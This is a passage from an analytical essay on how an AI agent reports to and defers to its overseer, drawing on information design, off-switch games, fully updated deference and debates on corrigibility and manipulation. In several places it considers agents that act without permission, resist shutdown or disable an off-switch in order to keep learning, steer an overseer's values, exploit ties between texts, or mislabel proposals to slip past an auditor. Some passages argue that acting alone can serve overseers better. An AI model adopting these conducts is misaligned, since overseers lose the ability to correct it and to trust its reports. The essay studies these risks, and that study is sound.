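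Kamenica and Gentzkow's main example is a warning about recommendations. A judge thinks that a defendant is guilty with probability 0.3 and wants to reach the right verdict, while the prosecutor always wants a conviction. The prosecutor chooses an investigation that always points to guilt if the defendant is guilty and does so with probability 3/7 if the defendant is innocent. It points to guilt in 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 60% of cases, and half of these defendants are guilty. This leaves the judge indifferent between convicting and acquitting, and they assume that an indifferent judge convicts. So the judge convicts 60% of defendants, while knowing that only 30% are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. The verdict is right 70% of the time, no more often than if the judge had acquitted everyone, whereas with the full facts it would have been right every time.

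An honest agent's recommendation can also do damage if the agent has the wrong utility function. Suppose the agent is sure that its overseer is the cost reader, but the overseer is actually the spender. If the agent sends "cheap", the spender declines and does well. If it sends "approve" for cheap proposals and "decline" for expensive ones, a spender who follows the advice gets −0.5 instead of +0.5. In theory the two summaries differ only in their labels, but a reader is more likely to understand "cheap" than to guess why an agent wrote "approve". This is a good reason to report the fact even when the agent is confident about the decision.

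An agent that is unsure of its overseer's values can still use the theory of recommendations, but it has to recommend a plan, meaning one action for each utility function the overseer might have. Murra-Anton, Rubbini and Serrano (2025), in *The Recommendation Principle in Information Design*, consider readers with a private type, which here is their utility function. They show that a sender can restrict itself to recommending plans exactly when, for every plan, the beliefs that make it optimal form a convex set. Readers who maximize expected utility meet this condition, because a plan that is best under two beliefs is also best under any mixture of them.

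If the overseer could be either the cost reader or the spender, the plan based on "cheap" is "approve if you want to save, decline if you have a budget to use up".

| State | Cost reader / spender | Cost reader / harm reader |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap and safe | Approve / decline | Approve / approve |
| Cheap and harmful | Approve / decline | Approve / decline |
| Expensive and safe | Decline / approve | Decline / approve |
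| Expensive and harmful | Decline / approve | Decline / decline |

The first pair needs only two plans, so one bit is enough for a lossless summary. The second pair needs four plans, or two bits. An agent with a list of possible overseers can merge states that call for the same plan. If none of the overseers is ever indifferent, merging any other states would hurt at least one of them. The agent doesn't need to know how likely each overseer is. "Low" and "high" weren't enough for the physician and the vet because their vaccine lots call for three different plans: use by both, by the vet only, or by neither.

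### Off-switch games

A closely related question is why an agent that wants to help a human should ever let that human overrule it. In 2017 Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell introduced the off-switch game, in which a robot can act, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a human decide. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) lists the principles behind the game. The robot's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it is initially uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them.

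*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) explains the game with an example from Russell. Rob, an AI assistant, is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, there is a 60% chance that Alice approves, and the booking is then worth 30 on average. If she refuses, she gets 0, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the human is rational, asking is never worse than acting alone, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action might be either good or bad.

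Alice doesn't need a report, because she knows everything that determines whether she'd like the hotel. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, by Garber, Subramani and colleagues, removes this assumption by giving the human and the assistant different private information. In one example, the assistant has written code to delete some files. It knows whether the code is for an old or a new operating system, and the human knows which of the two is installed. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

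| Installed system | Run old-system code | Run new-system code |
|---|---|---|
| Old | +3 | −5 |
| New | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks without saying what it knows, the human approves only on the new system, which is worth (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The best policy is to run old-system code without asking and ask about new-system code. The human still approves only on the new system, so this policy is worth (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. An assistant that shares the human's goals can therefore have a reason to act without permission, even though the human is perfectly rational.

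The installed system here plays the same role as the unknown direction of the overseer's preferences. Old-system code should be approved on one system and rejected on the other. If the assistant can send one bit, it can report which kind of code it has written, and the human will approve only code that suits the system. The expected payoff is then (3 + 5)/4 = 2, which is higher than under either policy without a message. Garber and colleagues prove that whenever the assistant can communicate everything it has observed, there is an optimal policy in which it always asks.

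If it can communicate only part of what it has observed, more communication doesn't always lead to more asking. The full version of the paper, *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), gives an example in which the assistant can make three different observations:

- With no choice of message, the assistant does best by always asking, which is worth 7.5.
- With two possible messages, it can act alone after one observation and use the messages to distinguish the other two, which is worth 9.75.
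- With three possible messages, it can report exactly what it observed and always ask. This is worth 10.25.

With the payoffs as printed, the assistant could also get 9.75 from two messages by always asking and using the same message for two of the observations. This ties with acting alone, but a small change in the payoffs makes acting alone strictly better.

Giving the human more information can have the same effect. Another version of the file-deletion example has three possible systems, numbered 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0. The assistant always asks when the human sees only the first digit, but asks about only one of the two kinds of code when the human sees the full number. The extra information allows a better division of labour, which raises the expected payoff from 1 to 4/3.

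Garber and colleagues point out that a request for permission itself conveys information. In the first file-deletion example, a human who knows the assistant's policy can infer from being asked that the code is for the new system. The calculation that seemed to support the circularity objection does not account for this, because it compared an agent that always asks with one that never does.

The cost reader and the harm reader would both approve a cheap, safe proposal and decline an expensive, harmful one. An agent that knows where they would disagree, but not which of them it has, could settle these two cases itself and ask only about the others, using its one bit to report "cheap but harmful" or "expensive but safe". The cost reader would approve the first and the harm reader the second. Both would then get 0.5, the value of the full facts, instead of the average of *p*/2 from always asking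 or never asking.

One drawback of this policy is that the agent acts without permission half of the time. The policy also relies on a complete list of possible overseers. If the overseer might be the spender, approving a cheap and safe proposal without asking is no longer harmless. Garber and colleagues add that the payoff in their game may not capture everything the human wants, so a policy that maximizes it is not always desirable. An overseer who wants to stay in control may reasonably prefer an agent that asks permission more often, even if the average result is worse.

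### When the agent has learned enough to stop asking

An agent that asks only because it is uncertain about its overseer's values has less reason to ask as it learns more. Alignment researchers call this the problem of fully updated deference. The agent can watch its overseer until it has nothing more to learn, then pursue its best estimate of what they want without consulting them. If it foresees this, it may resist being shut down now so that it can act on what it learns later. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports that the researchers who devised the off-switch game noticed a similar problem. If the agent can get the same information elsewhere, it may prefer to disable its off-switch, learn, and then decide.

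The reversed reader is a simple example. At first, the agent thinks the overseer is equally likely to be the cost reader or the spender, and that either would choose wrongly 10% of the time. Asking with the message "cheap" or "expensive" is then worth 0.5 × 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.4, because the overseer approves 90% of the proposals they should and 10% of those they shouldn't. Acting alone is still worth *q* − 1/2, where *q* is the probability that the overseer is the cost reader. The table shows what happens if all the overseer's decisions fit the cost reader.

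| Decisions observed | *q* | Acting alone | Asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.988 | 0.488 | 0.4 |

After two decisions, this agent does better without its overseer. In general, it stops deferring once it is more confident about what the overseer wants than about the overseer's ability to choose it. If the overseer never made mistakes, the agent would be certain what the overseer wants after one decision. Asking would then be no worse than acting alone, unless asking had some drawback, such as a delay.

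Neth makes a similar point about a single decision. Suppose Rob thinks that the value of the hotel to Alice is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking without asking is worth 40, and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5 if her answer always reflects her preference. If her answer is misleading with probability ε, asking is worth

$$0.9(1-\varepsilon)\times 45-0.1\,\varepsilon\times 5=40.5-41\varepsilon.$$

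This is less than 40 once ε is above about 1.2%. The less confident Rob in the first example would still ask if ε were anything below about 31%, since for him asking is worth 18 − 26ε and acting alone is worth 10. An error rate of 1% or 2% is plausible, because Alice's answer might be misleading due to a bad connection, or because she is lying or deceiving herself.

Rob could still listen to Alice before deciding, but with an error rate of 2%, Rob would book the hotel whatever she said, so listening would make no difference. Neth concludes that an agent can value information about our preferences without deferring to us. Some agents may not value the information at all. Standard theorems about the value of learning assume that an agent maximizes expected utility and is certain it will update its beliefs correctly. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may avoid evidence because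 it might be misleading.

One can reply that these are good reasons for an agent to stop asking. In the table, the overseer gets 0.488 from an agent that acts alone and only 0.4 from one that asks. *The Veto Variable* cites Milli and colleagues, who also conclude that if people aren't perfectly rational, acting on their underlying preferences can serve them better than following their instructions. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) shows something similar in firms. A manager does better to delegate a decision to a better-informed subordinate than to rely on that subordinate's reports, unless their conflict of interest is large relative to the manager's uncertainty. Keeping a veto is also usually worse for the manager than delegating fully, unless the conflict is extreme.

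The reply assumes that the agent has learned the right values, which is what people who want an off-switch are unsure about. A commenter in *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* agrees that uncertainty matters only while the agent still has something to learn, but doesn't find fully updated deference a very compelling objection. I think that is fair if the agent began with reasonable beliefs and interprets the evidence correctly, but otherwise it can become certain of something false.

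Suppose the agent thinks its overseer is either the cost reader or the harm reader, with equal probability, but the overseer is actually the spender. The agent again assumes that the overseer makes mistakes 10% of the time, and it watches the overseer decide one proposal of each kind with the full facts.

- The spender declines the cheap and safe proposal and approves the expensive and harmful one. Both choices would be mistakes for either of the readers the agent considers, so it learns nothing from them.
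- The spender declines the cheap and harmful proposal and approves the expensive and safe one. Each choice is nine times as likely from the harm reader as from the cost reader.

The agent now gives odds of 81 to 1 that its overseer is the harm reader, and more observations of the same kind will make it more confident. If it acts alone, it approves the safe proposals. Half of these are cheap and half are expensive, so on average they are worth 0 to the spender, who could have got 0.5 by deciding with the full facts.

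Designers can avoid part of this problem by giving the agent a reason to defer that doesn't depend on uncertainty. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) notes that the off-switch result requires an agent that is already trying to maximize the human's utility, and that building one is a difficult open problem. It offers a method of making an agent accept shutdown whatever its goal. Nayebi builds corrigibility into a small set of fixed utility functions, using a modified version of the partially observable game. Overman and Bayati separate the question of when to use limited oversight from the question of what the human wants. The fourth premise of the circularity objection fails for agents like these, because they still have a reason to ask when they know the overseer's values.

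But an agent that always asks must still decide what to report. If the agent in the last example can send only one bit, it will send "safe" or "harmful", because it is nearly certain that its overseer cares about danger. The spender can't use that message, so their decision is worth 0, the same as if the agent had acted alone. Their decision would be worth 0.5 if the agent could send two bits or first asked which facts mattered.

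## Choosing an explanation by how the overseer wants to deliberate

People who don't yet know what they want may still know how they want to decide. The billionaire who asked his valet about charities had no settled criteria, but he could still object to lies, flattery or a one-sided account. Paul Christiano's answer to Armstrong relies on preferences like these. To choose an explanation, an agent needs to know which ones its overseer would consider good, and it can know this without knowing which decision the overseer should reach.

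The reply is attractive because it covers overseers who are still making up their minds, whom the mathematics of summaries leaves out.

### The Petrov case

In September 2018 Armstrong tested this idea on a case modelled on Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm. In Armstrong's version, Petrov has already decided not to report the apparent attack, because its pattern seems unlikely. His AI system then asks whether he needs advice, and he requests documentation about malfunctions in computer detection. In the few minutes he has, the AI can start him on one of two introductory texts, and it can predict what he will do in each case.

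| What the AI does | What Petrov does next |
|---|---|
| Gives him text A | Warns his superiors, which may start a nuclear war |
| Gives him text B | Does not warn them |
| Says that it cannot answer | Warns them, because the conversation has disrupted his thinking |

Petrov wouldn't have warned anyone if the AI had kept quiet from the start, but it is too late for that. Refusing to answer now influences him as much as text A does. One commenter suggested telling Petrov that the available texts are inconclusive, which is more informative than "I can't answer" because it implies that a glitch and a real attack look alike. If true, that may be a better reply, but the AI could also predict its effect on him.

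Christiano answered that Petrov has preferences about the texts themselves. He would want a text that makes true claims, gets to the point quickly and engages his sympathies only in ways he endorses. The AI should give him the text he would consider better by those standards, rather than pick a decision and work backwards to the text that will produce it. Petrov isn't choosing his reading that way either, since if he already knew which decision he wanted, he wouldn't need to read anything.

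Let *q*(*m*) be how good Petrov would consider text *m*, *a*(*m*) the action he would take after reading it, and *U* a measure of how good each action is. The AI could then choose a text in two ways:

$$m^*=\arg\max_m q(m)\qquad\text{or}\qquad m^*=\arg\max_m U(a(m)).$$

Christiano recommends the rule on the left. Under that rule, the AI doesn't use *a*(*m*), though it may be able to calculate it. Petrov might slightly prefer warning his superiors to staying silent, but more strongly prefer to do whichever he would choose after thinking for a while. An AI that steered him towards the warning would satisfy the weaker preference and violate the stronger one.

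### Whether an agent can ignore what it predicts

Armstrong replied that preferences about deliberation are no more likely to be consistent than the preferences they are supposed to settle. Petrov may care about both human survival and loyalty without ever having had to choose between them, and what he reads may determine which he chooses. He probably has no view on how to resolve such conflicts, and few people except philosophers would. The AI must still act, knowing what will follow, so Armstrong concluded that it would end up imposing an outcome on Petrov. He also thought it dangerous for the AI to ignore the outcome, because the result might then drift at random or follow some hidden tendency in the definition of a good text.

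Another commenter answered that the trouble comes from using the prediction, not from having it. If the AI couldn't foresee Petrov's reaction, we would happily let it pick the more informative text. Petrov could also have picked a text himself without knowing where it would lead him, and nobody would call his eventual decision random. An AI that can predict his decision can still choose the text as if it couldn't, which leaves the decision to Petrov. But if the prediction affects which text the AI picks, the AI is also choosing the outcome. Christiano added that ignoring the prediction requires no special technology, since the AI only has to base its choice on other features of the texts.

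This is convincing when Petrov would consider one text better than the other. When he would consider them equally good, the AI has to break the tie some other way, and how it does so can matter a great deal.

Suppose an overseer of the four-state proposal wants a true, one-word report that names a problem if there is one. The agent writes "fine" if the proposal is cheap and safe, "harmful" if it is cheap and harmful, and "expensive" if it is expensive and safe. If it is both expensive and harmful, either "harmful" or "expensive" meets the request. The value of the report to each reader depends on which word the agent uses in that state.

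| Report on an expensive and harmful proposal | Cost reader | Harm reader | Strict reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "expensive" | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always "harmful" | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Either one, by tossing a coin | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.25 |

If the agent always writes "expensive" when a proposal is both expensive and harmful, then "harmful" can only mean that the proposal is cheap and harmful. A reader who cares only about cost and knows this rule can approve after "fine" or "harmful" and do as well as with the full facts. A reader who cares only about harm can't do as well, because "expensive" could describe a harmful proposal or a harmless one. If the agent always writes "harmful" instead, the second reader does as well as with the full facts and the first doesn't. So Armstrong is right that a gap in an overseer's preferences about explanations can determine whose concerns a report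 serves, even if the overseer would accept any report the agent might send.

Tossing a coin avoids favouring either reader, although an agent that knew each reader could serve them better. It also prevents the agent from exploiting ties. Suppose that for each of twenty decisions there are two equally good texts that would lead the overseer in opposite directions. An agent that tosses a coin will get the result it wants about ten times. An agent that breaks ties in its own favour will get that result all twenty times, without writing anything the overseer would object to. Nobody could detect this from one text, but a fair coin would favour the agent all twenty times only about once in a million tries.

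### What makes a fact relevant

The overseer in this example would probably break the tie by asking for the more relevant problem. A fact is relevant to a decision if learning it could change which action is best, and which action is best depends on the utility function. An overseer who asks only for "the most relevant fact" has referred to their values without revealing them. The agent would have to work out those values before it could comply, so the circularity objection would still apply. Christiano's standards include informativeness and usefulness, which raise the same issue.

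If the overseer instead names the fact, for example by saying "if there are two problems, tell me about the price", they have already used their own values to decide what they need to hear. The agent only has to know what they decided.

The resulting request contains much less information than the values it came from. With one bit available, there are seven useful ways to divide the four states, so an overseer can specify one in less than three bits. Their utility function for approving the proposal consists of four numbers, each of which could be anything. Each request is compatible with infinitely many utility functions, including opposite ones. For example, the cost reader and the spender have opposite utility functions, but both would ask about the price.

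Preferences about explanations can therefore provide the limited knowledge a summary needs, but only if they are specific enough to identify a topic. A preference for truth, clarity and brevity doesn't help choose between "cheap" and "harmful" when both are true. Even naming a topic may not be enough, since Petrov asked specifically about computer malfunctions and both texts fitted his request.

Overseers may also ask for the wrong thing. If the strict reader asks only whether a proposal is cheap, they will get an answer that is true, short and seemingly relevant but useless to them. An agent that knew the strict reader's utilities could correct the mistake, but one that knew only their stated preferences about explanations couldn't.

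### Motives and small errors

In a comment on *The limits of corrigibility*, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah argued that corrigibility depends on an agent's reasons for acting as well as the results. Suppose the valet encourages the billionaire to judge charities by their administrative costs. This is incorrigible if the valet does so because it makes charities easier to evaluate, but corrigible if the valet does so because the billionaire is very frugal. Ideally, Shah added, the valet would list all the approaches that might persuade the billionaire and ask which of them he would endorse.

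A sentence about administrative costs affects the billionaire the same way whatever the valet's motive. But the motive affects what the valet would say to other people. A valet who wanted an easy comparison would recommend the same criterion to a billionaire who had never cared about waste. The well-meaning valet needs to know that the billionaire is frugal, which is a small part of knowing his values.

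Christiano proposed testing for bad motives by having the overseer ask the agent what it is trying to achieve in a conversation. If it answers "to get you to believe X", the overseer can tell it to stop. If it hides its purpose, further questions will tend to reveal inconsistencies unless it invents an elaborate set of lies, which would be a much more blatant failure. Armstrong was less confident, because true answers can mislead. A valet manipulating a billionaire could say that the purpose of their conversation was to let the billionaire write his will to the best of his abilities, as the valet had been instructed to do, and this might not be a lie.

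Wei Dai, another participant in the discussion, described an agent that would pass the test honestly and still do damage. It sincerely tells its user that, according to its best understanding of moral philosophy, they should probably value something they currently don't, and offers to go through the arguments on both sides. But it gives too much weight to certain kinds of argument, and its efforts to make the arguments easy to follow also make them very persuasive. The user can get honest answers to as many questions as they like and still end up with the wrong values.

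Dai worried that even small errors of this kind "could snowball into large amounts of value drift". Christiano had suggested that corrigibility corrects itself, because an overseer who notices a fault can tell the agent to change. But the overseer judges the agent by their current values, and if the agent has already shifted those values, the overseer may no longer see a fault.

For example, suppose an overseer begins by giving price and danger equal weight, and each explanation wrongly shifts one percentage point of weight from danger to price. After fifty explanations, danger has no weight. If the errors were equally likely to go in either direction, the typical shift after fifty would be only about √50 ≈ 7 points. If the errors all went the same way but the overseer recovered a tenth of the accumulated shift before each new explanation, the shift would never exceed ten points. An agent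 that defers only to the overseer's current values doesn't provide that recovery.

Christiano accepted that an AI could change people's values in ways they would regret, but thought this less urgent than getting AI systems to try to help at all. He suggested that changes in work, schooling, family ties and religion over the last few centuries may have altered people's values against their wishes more than AI will. Dai wanted AI systems to be as competent at moral philosophy as at science and persuasion. They agreed that this was a separate problem from corrigibility but disagreed about how big it was. The drift in values from one report on one migration is probably negligible, but it could matter a great deal for someone who reads an agent's explanations every day for years.

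### Counsel and manipulation

Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants to train AI systems to defer to human control as their only objective, with no moral values alongside it. Harms discussed the idea in a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin. An AI like this couldn't rely on a general sense of decency to keep it from manipulating people, so its notion of corrigibility would have to exclude manipulation. In 2024 Harms tried to express that notion as a formula:

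$$\mathrm{corrigibility}(\pi)=\mathrm{empowerment}(\pi)\times\mathrm{sim}\big(P(V\mid\pi),\,P(V\mid\pi_0)\big).$$

Here π is the AI's way of behaving, π₀ is doing nothing, and *V* is the overseer's values. Empowerment measures how much the AI increases the overseer's ability to get what they value through their own actions. The similarity term compares two probability distributions over the overseer's values, one with the AI's involvement and one without it. It ranges from 1, if they are identical, to 0, if they don't overlap. One option Harms gives for this term is *e*^(−*D*), where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions.

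Suppose that without the AI, an overseer would be equally likely to end up as a cost reader or a harm reader. The AI briefs them on past accidents, which raises the probability that they become a harm reader to 80%. The divergence is 0.8 ln 1.6 + 0.2 ln 0.4 ≈ 0.19, so the similarity is about 0.82. The similarity would be the same if the AI had caused this change with faked photographs. The formula penalizes good advice and manipulation equally if they change the overseer's values by the same amount.

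Harms recognized this and pointed out that the formula would discourage an AI even from talking about the history of philosophy. It would also discourage the AI from protecting its overseer against other people. If a lobbyist would have changed the overseer's values had the AI done nothing, stopping the lobbyist makes those values less similar to the baseline. Harms called the formula obviously inadequate in this respect and later added a warning that it was critically flawed.

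In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026), Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make AI systems safe if they work like human brains, objects to Harms's formula, arguing that even a plain fact can change what somebody wants. Harms replied in the comments that the formula concerns only terminal values, the things a person cares about for their own sake. Under this reading, the AI may tell an overseer that a shop is closed, which changes their plan to go there, but may not tell them harrowing stories about the suffering of pigs in order to change how much they care about pigs. Byrnes then conceded that the objection might be overstated, but saw no way to build such an abstract distinction into the motives of a brain-like AI.

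The distinction is also hard to observe. After reading a report, an overseer may start to decline more proposals because they think harm is more likely or because they mind it more. Bertschinger and Rauh showed that a change in a reader's prior can have exactly the same effect as a change in their utility function, so we can't tell from the overseer's choices alone which has happened. Asking the overseer how likely they think harm is would help, but some messages change both beliefs and values. A story about pigs may contain facts about how much pigs suffer, and a reader could reasonably respond to those facts by caring more.

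An AI could learn from examples which kinds of influence people consider acceptable, without being given a formal definition. This is close to Christiano's proposal. Byrnes doubts that it would restrain a brain-like AI that also had strong goals of its own, because the AI could gradually shift the human judgements it was meant to respect. It might also describe whatever it did as helpful advice, as people who become good at influencing others tend to do. Byrnes's essay makes no claim about language models. One commenter thought that the problem had no exact solution but might have a satisfactory one, in which the overseer tells the AI to avoid anything the overseer would consider manipulative and to ask about borderline cases. Another replied that an AI could lead someone through a series of steps that they accepted at the time, even if the whole sequence would have appalled them in advance.

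Byrnes raises a more direct problem for an agent that ignores the effects of its explanations. One of the most valuable things an advanced AI could do is discover something new and counterintuitive and explain it to people. To explain it well, the AI has to notice where listeners are confused and try another approach, which requires caring whether they understand. Byrnes would like the AI to resemble a "disagreeable nerd" who keeps trying to set people straight. But such an AI chooses its words for their effect on what people believe, and beliefs are hard to separate from desires.

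A commenter suggested that the AI should try to get people to fully understand the evidence and arguments, not to accept the conclusion. For example, if the AI found strong evidence that some AI system was misaligned, it would make sure people understood that evidence. If they then dismissed it because of a bias, the AI wouldn't look for a way around the bias.

Petrov's AI could apply a version of this idea by choosing the text that brings his beliefs closest to what they would be if he had time to read everything. Suppose the complete documentation would leave him thinking there was a 5% chance of a real attack, while text A alone would leave him at 40% and text B alone at 10%. He will warn his superiors if he thinks the chance is above 20%. The AI should give him text B, because it leaves him closer to 5%. If the complete documentation would have left him at 35%, the AI should give him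 text A, even though he will then issue the warning. The AI considers what Petrov will believe after reading each text, but its choice depends on the evidence and not on which decision it would like him to make.

This is a reasonable way to reconcile Christiano's proposal with Byrnes's objection when the overseer is uncertain about a fact, but it requires the agent to judge correctly what the complete evidence supports. Another commenter pointed out that a sincere conspiracy theorist is just as eager to be understood as the nerd Byrnes describes, and may not be able to tell which one they are.

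It helps less when the overseer is uncertain about values. The billionaire could read everything ever written about every charity and still not know whether to care more about animals or about people close to home. His answer might depend on which he read about first, so the valet has no single final opinion to aim for when deciding what to put on top of the pile.

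## Letting the overseer ask for what the summary leaves out

The valet could ask the billionaire which part of the pile he wants to see first. Answering takes some of the billionaire's time, but people can usually name a topic much faster than they can read about every topic.

Suppose the agent in the four-state example doesn't know whether its overseer is the cost reader or the harm reader. The agent can send one bit, but the overseer can send one bit first. The agent asks "price or danger?", the overseer picks one, and the agent reports only on that. The cost reader then approves exactly the cheap proposals, and the harm reader exactly the safe ones. Each gets 0.5, the same as they would get with the full facts. Without the question, if the agent believed the overseer was the cost reader with probability *p* of at least 1/2, the most it could achieve on average would be *p*/2.

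The saving grows with the number of facts. If an overseer of the migration cares about only one of the 2,000 answers and knows which, they can name it in eleven bits and the agent can reply in one, for a total of twelve bits instead of 2,000.

### What is left for the overseer to decide

The circularity objection applies here too. If the agent is sure that its overseer is either the cost reader or the harm reader, it can infer the whole utility function from the answer "price". It could then approve the cheap proposals itself and also get 0.5, so reporting back seems to add nothing.

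Reporting back does help if the agent misinterprets the answer. The spender would also say "price", and an agent acting alone would then approve the cheap proposals. If the agent reports the price instead, the spender can approve the expensive ones they want.

The agent might also mistake "price" for "danger". If it acted alone, it would approve the safe proposals, half of which are expensive, and the reader who cares about cost would see only that the work had gone ahead. If it reported "safe", that reader would notice that it had answered a different question and could ask again.

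An auditor can also check a report without knowing what the overseer values, for example by comparing "cheap" with the invoice. Suppose an agent wants every proposal approved, so it calls all forty cheap when about twenty are expensive. If the auditor checks each proposal with probability 1/10, the agent escapes detection with probability 0.9^20, or about 12%. If the agent had instead approved all forty itself, the auditor would have to know which ones the overseer would have wanted in order to find the mistakes. But an audit of the answers can't reveal that the overseer asked about the wrong thing, such as the price of work that is harmful.

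### The list of possible questions

The overseer can't ask a good question without knowing what there is to ask about. The agent could provide a list, but a list of 2,000 questions is as long as the report it was meant to replace. A shorter list is a kind of summary, and somebody has to decide what goes on it. If the overseer needs another list to choose between possible lists, the same problem seems to recur without end.

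In practice it ends quickly, because each list can be far shorter than the material it leads to. Suppose the agent sorts the questions into thirteen areas, divides each area into thirteen topics, and puts at most twelve questions under each topic. The overseer reads thirteen lines to pick an area, thirteen more to pick a topic, and then up to twelve answers, for a total of at most 38 lines. These fit on a single page, which is as much as one practitioner in Felder and colleagues' paper was willing to read.

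If each of the 2,000 answers is equally likely to be the one the overseer needs, a fixed page of fifty answers will include it 2.5% of the time. With the lists, the overseer finds it if they make both choices correctly. If they get each choice right 80% of the time, they find the answer 64% of the time. Even at 20% per choice, they find it 4% of the time. They can also go back and try another topic if they open the wrong one, whereas a fixed page gives them no other answers to try.

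A fixed page does better if most overseers need the same things. If 90% of them needed one of the same fifty answers, printing those fifty would give 90% of overseers the answer they need, compared with 64% for the lists. But the agent can combine the two methods, because the lists leave twelve lines of the page free for answers that almost anyone would want, such as whether customers will lose their data. Choosing those twelve requires some assumptions about what people value, but a mistake does less damage when the overseer can still ask for the rest.

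Unlike a summary, a list of questions also doesn't have to depend on the state. "Will payments fail?" is a sensible question whether or not they will. People from security, finance and customer support could therefore each add the questions that matter to them before the agent starts work. Letting the agent write the list after seeing the facts is riskier, since it could leave out payments precisely because they are going to fail.

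Even an honest starting text affects what people ask. *Enhancing Investor Engagement with AI-Summarized Disclosures* (2025) describes a field experiment in China that gave investors an AI-written summary of a company's annual report during an online call with its managers. The researchers chose the companies at random. Companies with a summary received 46% more questions than the others, and more of the questions came from less experienced investors. The summary probably helped people who would otherwise have said nothing, but the questions also followed its topics more closely.

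### Short versions that the reader can expand

An agent can also offer a short version with more detail underneath. On Amazon, for example, shoppers can read an AI summary of customer reviews and then the reviews themselves. *First Impressions* (2026) uses these summaries as its setting.

Information theorists study this arrangement as successive refinement. *Learning to compress and search visual data in large-scale systems* (2019) illustrates it with an image sent over connections of different speeds. Everyone receives a coarse version, and people with faster connections also receive finer details.

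Let *R*(*D*) be the fewest bits that keep the average distortion at or below *D*. The sender first transmits *R*₁ bits, which give a distortion of *D*₁, then adds more to reach a total of *R*₂ bits and a smaller distortion *D*₂. Refinement wastes no bits if *R*₁ = *R*(*D*₁) and *R*₂ = *R*(*D*₂), so that each version is as short as if it had been prepared alone. *Universality of Logarithmic Loss in Lossy Compression* states that this is possible exactly when there are an optimal coarse version and an optimal fine version such that the coarse one adds no information about the source once the fine one is known, which makes it a garbling of the fine one in Blackwell's terms.

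*Strong Successive Refinability and Rate-Distortion-Complexity Tradeoff* (2015) notes that only some sources and distortion measures meet this condition. Normally distributed values with squared error do. For them, each bit per value reduces the smallest possible error to a quarter, so one bit leaves 1/4 of the variance and two bits leave 1/16. A second bit used to describe the error that remains after the first also leaves 1/16, so sending the bits in stages loses nothing.

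Log loss works for every discrete source whose symbols are independent draws from one distribution. In the four-state example, "cheap?" removes one bit of uncertainty and "safe?" removes the other, so under log loss either question can come first. *Successive Refinement for Lossy Compression of Individual Sequences* (2025) studies two-stage descriptions of particular sequences without assuming that a random process produced the sequences.

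The classical results apply to long sequences that the sender compresses together, and a single measurement can behave differently. Suppose a temperature is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 30 degrees. To minimize the average squared error with two bins, we should divide the range at 15. With three bins, we should divide it at 10 and 20, which gives an error of 8.3. If we had to keep the division at 15 and split one of the halves, the error would be 11.7.

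Refinement can also fail because the short and long versions serve different purposes. *The Multi-layer Information Bottleneck Problem* (2017) proves this for the case where the short version has to describe one quantity and the long version has to describe another, independent one. The best description of either quantity contains nothing about the other. For example, if an agent writes "cheap?" for the cost reader and then adds detail for the harm reader, the harm reader has to read one bit they can't use.

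The best short and long summaries can be unrelated, even for one reader. The technicians repairing a server wanted to know its region if there was room for four messages, but its software version if there was room for five. If an agent reports the region first and then adds the version, the technician has read about the region unnecessarily.

Readers may also stop too early, because a longer version can add more than the short one did. Suppose there are two data centres and three services. Isolating the right data centre is now worth 8, restarting the right service is worth 21, a wrong choice is worth −1,000, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the agent has only two possible messages, its report is worth at most 8, which it gets by identifying the data centre. With a third, it can identify the service instead, which raises the value by 13 to 21. An engineer who expected each extra message to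 help less than the one before would underestimate the longer report.

A layered summary works well for readers whose best short version is part of their best long one. This is true of the overseers who had to choose a budget and decide how to release the work, and who cared more about the budget. Their best one-bit report answers "cheap?", and their best two-bit report also answers "safe?". When the best short version isn't part of the best long one, the agent can ask how long the overseer plans to read, then write a separate report to fit that time. The overseer can answer that question without explaining their values.

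### Readers who do not know the selection rule

The value of a summary also depends on whether the reader knows how the agent chose what to include. Suppose a reader gains 1.5 by approving a proposal that is both cheap and safe, and loses 1 by approving any other. The agent can mention only one fact and prefers to report good news. It writes "safe" whenever the proposal is safe, "cheap" if it is cheap but unsafe, and "expensive" if it is neither.

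A reader who knows this rule can infer from "cheap" that the proposal is harmful, but one who thinks the agent picks a fact at random will still give the proposal an even chance of being safe, and will approve it.

| State | Message | Result if the reader knows the rule | Result if the reader assumes a random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap and safe | "Safe" | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| Cheap and harmful | "Cheap" | 0 | −1 |
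| Expensive and safe | "Safe" | −1 | −1 |
| Expensive and harmful | "Expensive" | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | +0.125 | −0.125 |

Every message is true, but the mistaken reader would have done better with no messages, because they would have declined every proposal and got 0. Asking a question solves this problem. A reader who asks "is it cheap?" knows why the answer is about the price, and averages 0.125 by approving the cheap proposals.

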